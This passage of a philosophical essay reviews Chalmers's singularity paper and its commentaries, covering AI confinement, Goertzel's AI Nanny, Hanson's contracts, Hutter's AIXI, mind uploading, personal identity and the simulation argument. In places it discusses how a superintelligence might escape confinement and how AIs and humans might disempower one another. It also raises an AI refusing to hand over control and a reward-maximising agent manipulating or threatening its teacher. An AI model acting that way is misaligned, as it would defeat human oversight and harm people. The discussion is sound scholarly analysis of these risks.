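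This is also why he wants the first systems to be averse to creating successors. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next, which would slow the explosion. He calls the method "very far from foolproof" and warns that financial and military competition may lead developers to ignore constraints of any kind. A further difficulty, clearer now than when he wrote, is that developers who want better models already use their current ones to help build the next, regardless of any aversion the models may have.

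Chalmers's last maxim is to test early systems in a virtual world, where people could observe them before letting them act in the real one. He thinks this confinement would be useful for early AI and AI+, but that no one could confine a superintelligence that wanted to get out. Heylighen objects that an AI confined to a virtual environment would be much less capable. Chalmers sees this as partly an advantage, because people could examine the early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion. If they didn't like what they found, they might not be entitled to switch the simulation off, since that would be "a form of genocide" if the systems were conscious, but they could slow it down and work on something else.

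Yampolskiy analyses confinement in much more detail and holds that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to think it is benign. Chalmers isn't sure he agrees, because someone will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign. This is a good reason to release one only if people can tell which systems are benign, but Yampolskiy's rule has a similar weakness, because it protects people only if every developer follows it.

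### A nanny or a contract

Two contributors propose other ways to deal with the danger. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), imagines an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance. It would protect people from dangerous technologies, including AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and would either prevent a singularity permanently or delay it until people knew how to bring about a good one. In an earlier article, Goertzel says it isn't entirely clear that anyone could build such a system, but concludes that it is probably possible.

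Chalmers thinks the idea deserves serious thought but doubts that an AI nanny could be built in time. It would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was finished, someone would probably have built an ordinary AI at the next level up, making the nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this. But it would take enormous coordination, and a single breakaway group could make the outcome worse than if no one had tried.

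Another objection, which the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI* attributes to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, is that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. This seems to me more serious, because it would remain even if the whole world cooperated. For example, the nanny is supposed to hand over control to another AI at a set time, and a system with the wrong values might not do so.

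Hanson thinks conflict between people and machines is nothing special. Every generation has to live alongside a younger one that becomes more capable and may not share its loyalties. People already manage this with contracts, saving while they are strong and relying on younger people to honor the contracts when they are weak. They could also pay younger generations to preserve certain loyalties. Hanson wants the law to enforce such contracts strictly, so that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining a legal order they also need. He considers this far easier and safer than trying to prove that no future machine will ever have bad values.

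Chalmers replies that the machines would be vastly more powerful than people, so he doubts the comparison with old and young. People might not have enough to offer the machines, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. Even among humans, he notes, the meeting of indigenous and invading societies is not an encouraging precedent. Any laws the machines made might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. So Chalmers thinks Hanson's approach also needs machines with suitable values.

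Hanson replies in *When Is "Soon"?* that Chalmers tacitly assumes a sudden takeover by a single machine. If growth merely speeds up, he argues, each generation will be about as powerful as the one before it, which has kept conflicts between generations manageable in the past. He imagines that a few people from each generation have their brains preserved in plastic and revived over the next thousand generations, and asks why this should make the conflict unmanageable.

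Hanson is right that great change "within centuries" doesn't by itself create a dangerous gap. However, Chalmers's third premise allows only decades between AI+ and AI++. Someone could live to see machines go from slightly above human level to as far above it as humans are above mice, even if no single machine took over the world. Contracts might still protect each generation of machines from the next. But people would be more like the revived brains, who might cause no trouble for society but would be at the mercy of their hosts.

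Salib and Goldstein (2026) have recently defended the legal approach. They use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict harms both. They propose giving AIs basic private-law rights like those corporations have, such as the right to make contracts, so that AIs would have something to lose. Chalmers's first worry applies here too, though, since trade prevents conflict only as long as people have something to offer.

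### What superintelligence would be like

Marcus Hutter thinks people will eventually lose control of the machines' goals, whatever goals they choose at the start. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of competing software agents. Those that want computing resources will tend to get more of them and spread, while the others die out. Soon most agents will want resources, and they will limit their hostility only when doing so benefits them, much as modern countries have mostly replaced war with economic competition. This outcome is a problem for Chalmers's advice because it can happen without any designer making a mistake, though it does require many competing agents. Hutter grants that a single world government or a single mind could produce a more peaceful world, perhaps with less privacy and freedom, but he sets those cases aside.

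Hutter also suggests studying superintelligence through AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would make the best possible decisions in any environment if it had infinite computing power. Its only goal is to maximise its reward. He thinks such an agent would probably trust a teacher, and probably also manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. His arguments are mostly informal, and no one can build AIXI, but they illustrate why rewarding good behaviour may not be enough.

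According to Hutter, what people would see of an explosion depends on its direction. In an inward explosion, the machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. People outside would soon be unable to follow, and might eventually see only noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random. In an outward explosion, the machines take over more and more matter, and people can only flee, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape. The machines themselves might not notice anything if their whole world sped up evenly. Chalmers expects more of the explosion to be visible. He thinks an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and that the machines could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, or notice that better algorithms had changed how they think.

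Burton Voorhees considers the senses as well as thought, and asks what would happen if artificial senses improved exponentially. Heylighen doubts that anyone can simulate even the senses humans have, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to refine. If artificial senses did improve as Voorhees imagines, superintelligent machines might differ from people in what they perceive as well as in how well they reason.

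Murray Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, asks whether people could understand an AI+ at all. He starts from Wittgenstein's remark that we would not understand a lion if it could talk, because we don't share its form of life. An AI+ might be stranger still. Shanahan thinks that humans have a built-in habit of dividing the world into a self and everything else, and that this habit causes both their fear of death and their endless arguments about consciousness. An AI without a biological heritage might not have the habit. If software minds regularly split and merged, for example, they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self.

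Shanahan calls a mind that has moved beyond this division "post-reflective". It probably wouldn't be selfish like the machines in films, and it might have no wish to improve itself or create successors. In that case the explosion would stop at AI+, and something like satori, the Zen Buddhist term for enlightenment, would be a defeater. Shanahan doesn't predict this, and he allows that AI++ could arrive before any machine became post-reflective, and that powerful and destructive machines might never become so. Chalmers remarks that Shanahan's superintelligent beings share Shanahan's own philosophical sympathies, and jokes that by the same reasoning they will certainly be dualists. He thinks it more likely that they will have insights nobody has anticipated.

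Most of Chalmers's maxims still apply if people can't foresee what a superintelligence would think or want, because they are about the first systems, which people will build themselves and which will be closest to the human level. Uncertainty about later systems is, if anything, a reason to go slowly. It is a bigger problem for testing a system before trusting it, since testers who don't understand its motives may be unable to tell whether it is benign. It also makes it riskier to leave later generations of machines to AI+, as Chalmers suggests, because people might not be able to check what AI+ had decided to preserve.

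## Whether an uploaded person would be conscious and would survive

Even if the machines were friendly, it would be unclear what place humans would have among them. Chalmers sees four possible futures for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolated people would have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lived in a virtual world. Chalmers compares this to refusing all progress made elsewhere. Living among the machines as inferiors would make human lives less significant, and it might not work because the machines would run enormously faster. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He expects this to require **uploading**, moving a mind from a brain to a computer, because even an enhanced biological brain probably can't keep up in the long run.

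He describes three main forms:

- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze the brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a computer model. Many people expect this form to become feasible first.
- **Gradual uploading.** Tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to do what each neuron does, and take over its work, until no neurons are left.
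- **Nondestructive uploading.** A scanner records the brain without harming it. It would need far finer detail than today's brain imaging, and in 2010 Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon.

Greenfield doubts that any of this is realistic, because neurons keep adapting to new situations. She considers replacing them one by one logical in theory but, in Awret's paraphrase, "meaningless and unhelpful" in reality. Chalmers replies that a simulation can include the adaptation too. Greenfield says that this would require simulating the biochemistry behind it, which Chalmers considers a difference in degree. Plotnitsky suggests that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. But here too an approximation is enough, as long as it differs from the original by no more than roughly the brain's ordinary background noise.

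### Whether the upload would have experiences

If the upload isn't conscious, uploading is pointless for the person who does it. Some philosophers, including Searle and Block, lean towards biological theories, on which only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. Nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he sees no difference in principle between the two.

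Chalmers's main argument uses gradual uploading, in which chips replace a person's neurons. It assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do, so that each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour then never changes, and they keep saying that everything seems normal. Their experience could vanish suddenly during the process, fade out, or stay.

If experience vanished suddenly during gradual replacement, replacing one component would have to end it. That component could then be replaced piece by piece, raising the same question. Eventually, either experience would fade after all, or a single neuron or part of a neuron would make the difference between full consciousness and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If experience faded, there would be people who saw only in black and white, say, while functioning perfectly and believing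 that they saw every colour. They would be badly wrong about their own experience without being confused about anything else. Chalmers concludes that experience most probably stays. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) also sets out a related argument meant to show that the character of experience stays the same. If so, consciousness is more like computation than wetness, because a simulated computer really is a computer, while a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

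Prinz objected to this at a seminar on the paper, which the philosopher Richard Brown describes in a blog post, *The Singularity, Again*. Prinz argued that the upload says it is conscious only because Chalmers has stipulated that it behaves exactly like someone who is, so the argument begs the question against anyone who thinks biology matters. Brown suggested a free trial, in which people upload themselves, examine their experience carefully, and return to their brains to see what they remember. Prinz wasn't convinced, because the memories could be false.

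Prinz's objection is only partly fair. Chalmers relies on the upload's testimony, but also on how strange it would be for a rational person to be so wrong. A biological theorist can easily explain the error, though, because the chips would keep producing the same beliefs whether or not any experience was left. The argument shows that biological theories have an odd consequence, which their supporters may be willing to accept. Brown's trial has the same problem, since a perfect upload would form the same memories either way. Chalmers also predicts that most people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have been through partial uploading. He is probably right, but they would be just as convinced if he were wrong about consciousness.

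### Dennett, Kurzweil and Brown on consciousness

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praises the target paper's clarity but reads it as "a mystery story of sorts". He thinks its real subject is Chalmers's further-fact view of consciousness, which holds that knowing all the physical facts about a system doesn't settle what, if anything, it experiences. The usual example is Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room, and so doesn't know what it is like to see red. Dennett thinks the replacement argument undermines this view, because if a system with the right organisation must be conscious, it is hard to see what further fact remains.

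Chalmers answers that fading experience would be strange but isn't logically impossible. Even if it were impossible, the argument would show only that a brain and its silicon equivalent are either both conscious or both not. He summarizes this as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out": someone should see as large a gap between chips and experience as they see between neurons and experience, even if they see none.

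This is a good answer to Dennett's charge, though it doesn't show that there is a gap. Dennett then offers seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers believes in one, under headings such as faith and fame. Chalmers calls these hopeless, because many people without his supposed motives also believe in the gap. He grants that so many people could share a subtle illusion, and wishes Dennett would return to looking for it seriously. Chalmers later took up a closely related project himself in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), which asks why people think consciousness is hard to explain.

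Kurzweil is among those who agree with Chalmers. In Chalmers's account, Kurzweil thinks it takes a "leap of faith" to believe that anyone else is conscious, but also that machines that seem conscious almost certainly will be. Chalmers uses this to show that his own combination of views isn't just a personal quirk. Whether consciousness goes with biology or with organisation is a separate question from whether it is something over and above the physical facts.

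Brown's commentary concerns zombies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) defines as beings exactly like us in all physical respects but without conscious experience. If zombies are possible, materialism seems to be false, as Chalmers is well known for arguing. Brown tries to show that a materialist can accept zombies. Suppose consciousness is biological, so a simulated person has no experiences. If the simulated world copies our physics perfectly, the simulated person is a physical duplicate of a real one, and therefore a zombie.

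Chalmers denies that a simulated brain is a physical duplicate of the original, because it consists of silicon rather than neurons. It duplicates only what the original does, and biological materialists already accept that such a duplicate could be unconscious. Simulated scientists would find what they call "neurons" in one another's heads, but their word would refer to something different from ours. This seems right, and if so, Brown's case doesn't threaten the zombie argument. Chalmers does grant Brown the smaller point that the inhabitants of some virtual worlds would become dualists. In those worlds, the processes that control the inhabitants' behaviour would run separately from the simulated physics, so they would find no brains in their heads. Brown notes that they could become dualists even if none of them were conscious.

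### Whether the upload would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So even if the right organisation is enough for consciousness, it isn't enough for survival.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 34% leaned towards a psychological view, on which people survive through memories and other mental connections, 17% towards a biological one, on which the brain or organism has to survive, and 12% towards the view that survival is a further fact beyond both. The survey didn't ask about uploading, but it did ask about a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a copy from new matter, which 38% considered survival and 31% death.

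Chalmers gives one argument on each side. The pessimistic argument starts from nondestructive uploading, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave then, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise seems natural because BioDave would keep Dave's house and friends. An optimist could reject the second premise and say that Dave survives as whichever being continues him most closely, which is DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. But then whether Dave survives depends on what happens to someone else. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, like dividing a brain and putting each half in its own body. The philosopher Derek Parfit holds that the original person is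 not identical to either half but stands in a relation to both that matters just as much as identity. It is still hard to say which of them should get the house. In a later essay, Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with uploading, points out that each would be equally convinced of being the survivor, and criticises the habit of simply accepting the biological one's claim.

The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading:

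1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So he survives instant uploading, even though it destroys his brain.

To support the first line, Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and harder if they replace a single neuron at a time. If he dies gradually instead, then perhaps everyone does, since brains also replace their matter over the years. If Dave stays awake throughout, he also has a single continuous stream of consciousness, which Chalmers considers very strong evidence of survival. Chalmers reaches the second line by speeding up the process from years to hours to seconds, since no particular speed seems to determine whether Dave survives.

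The arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is wrong. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should reject the optimistic argument's second premise, because the intermediate stages may be what preserves identity. A ship remains the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one at a time, but an exact copy built from scratch is a different ship.

Others have since debated whether speed can matter in this way. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that people should accept both methods or neither. If speed made a difference, there would have to be either a sharp cut-off at some rate of replacement or a range of speeds at which people partly survive, and they find neither credible. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the same problem already arises for trees and cars. A tree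 survives losing and regrowing its leaves, but would not survive having all its cells replaced in an instant.

Weber's explanation is that a persisting object causes its own later states, mainly through parts it already has. He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 of the 100 parts are old after ten units. At five parts per unit the number is 85, at ten it is 70, and if all the parts are replaced at once it is zero. The example shows how speed could matter, but the result depends in large part on the waiting period. Weber says that a chip becomes part of the brain by taking part in its activity, and a perfect chip does that immediately. He also assumes that people survive only if their mental hardware does, which many optimists would deny. Still, he makes it harder to dismiss the difference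 between gradual and instant uploading as arbitrary.

### Continuity, and whether anyone survives anyway

Corabi and Schneider doubt that people could survive either kind of uploading. Destructive uploading could take a person from a body in Australia to a computer in the United States without the person passing through the places in between, and they argue that objects don't move like that. Chalmers offers Yale University as a counterexample. He says it moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713, and that one can imagine a decree moving it instantly. (Yale actually moved from Saybrook a few years later, but this doesn't affect the point.) The example shows that some objects can move this way, but leaves open whether people can. A university's location depends partly on people's agreement, while a person's location, like a tree's, doesn't seem to.

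Corabi and Schneider object that even gradual uploading involves a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into existence. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the process, because a working system exists throughout, first 99% biological, then 98%, and so on. They also argue that if gradual uploading preserved continuity of consciousness, one could upload the same person gradually to two places. Chalmers replies that two computers could hardly both be working parts of one brain without forming a single system with it. If they did eventually separate, this would be another case of fission, which is a puzzle with or without uploading. Chalmers's arguments are stronger here. Schneider hasn't changed her mind, though, and later told Nautilus that uploading would be "suicide".

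Dainton agrees with Chalmers that continuity is important and develops this idea into a theory. Because people survive dreamless sleep, when the stream of consciousness stops, he counts two periods of experience as continuous if they would have belonged to one stream had the person been conscious in between. On this view, people survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading. Chalmers isn't sure the theory works, because keeping the person conscious might itself change the facts about who survives. Wiley, in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, objects to the whole approach, pointing to existing medical cases that ought to destroy the stream. He thinks identity depends on the memories a person has at a given moment and doesn't require continuity over time.

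In *She won't be me*, Blackmore thinks that nobody survives from one moment to the next, uploaded or not. Chalmers had described this as a pessimistic way of putting what he calls the deflationary view, that there is no deep fact about survival, only physical and mental connections between earlier and later people. Blackmore finds her view liberating. Her present self will soon be gone, along with its fears and troubles, but its actions will still affect how happy and moral later selves are.

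Chalmers doesn't decide between the deflationary view and the view that survival is a further fact. If survival is a further fact, he thinks gradual uploading very probably preserves it, but it is unclear whether destructive uploading does. If the deflationary view is correct, he thinks gradual uploading is nearly as good as ordinary survival and destructive uploading is not much worse. Gradual uploading is the safest choice either way, and he would happily take it. In his reply he leans further towards Blackmore and suspects that there may be no good reason to care about one's own future in the special way people do. But he finds this concern impossible to give up, and if people come to feel it for their uploads, he thinks uploading will be just as good as ordinary survival.

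This advice depends on the earlier argument about consciousness. If biological theories of consciousness are true, gradual uploading is the most deceptive option, because the person would keep saying they were fine while their experience disappeared.

People who die before uploading is possible might have their brains frozen, or hope that a superintelligence will reconstruct them from scans, recordings and writings. Chalmers finds reconstruction problematic because, if he had a twin with an identical scan, it is hard to see how using one scan rather than the other could produce a different person. He plans to keep writing about uploading so that his successors may reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

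### Whether people already live in a simulation

If computers can support conscious minds, we might already be simulated, and Bostrom's simulation argument gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Suppose that a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours become able to simulate whole histories like their own, and that each of these runs *N* such simulations on average. If the histories have similar populations, the share of people who are simulated is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). With *f* at 1% and *N* at a million, that is 99.99%. So either hardly any civilisations reach that stage, or those that do run hardly any such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. According to Harris in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom puts the probability of the last possibility at about 20%.

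Dainton spends much of his commentary on the possibility that we live in a simulation and concludes, in Awret's summary, that it may be quite a bit more likely than it seems. Chalmers holds that tables and chairs would still exist in a simulation, and that people would only have been wrong about what they are ultimately made of. Dainton objects that a computation contains no real space unless its parts have the right spatial arrangement. Chalmers considers this the best objection to his view, but answers that relativity and quantum mechanics have already cast doubt on space as people intuitively imagine it, and nobody concludes that space doesn't exist. He has kept to this position, and in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* he maintains that life in a perfect simulation could be roughly as good as life outside one.

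Prinz argues that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already and we are probably simulations created by superintelligent beings. He thinks they would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. Chalmers replies that most simulations will probably run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might run millions of universes overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. A simulation that nobody watches or talks to has little chance of influencing anyone outside, so the scientists would have no reason to fear us. This is a reasonable answer to Prinz's particular worry, but the scientists may have no reason to keep the simulation running once they have their statistics.

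Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why anyone would run so many complete simulations. Even a research project might need to simulate only a small region for a short time. This is a problem for Chalmers's scenario of millions of universes simulated overnight, and for Prinz's argument, which requires simulated people to outnumber unsimulated people.

Prinz's two objections to Chalmers also conflict. Bostrom's argument works only if simulated people can be conscious, but at the seminar Prinz said that biology matters to consciousness and that nobody could know whether an upload was conscious. If consciousness requires biology, we can't be simulations of the kind Bostrom describes, because we are conscious. Other theories of consciousness may have a similar effect. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) argue that if panpsychism (roughly, the theory that everything is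 conscious) is true, people may be able to live in a simulation only as real brains in vats, wired to a computer.
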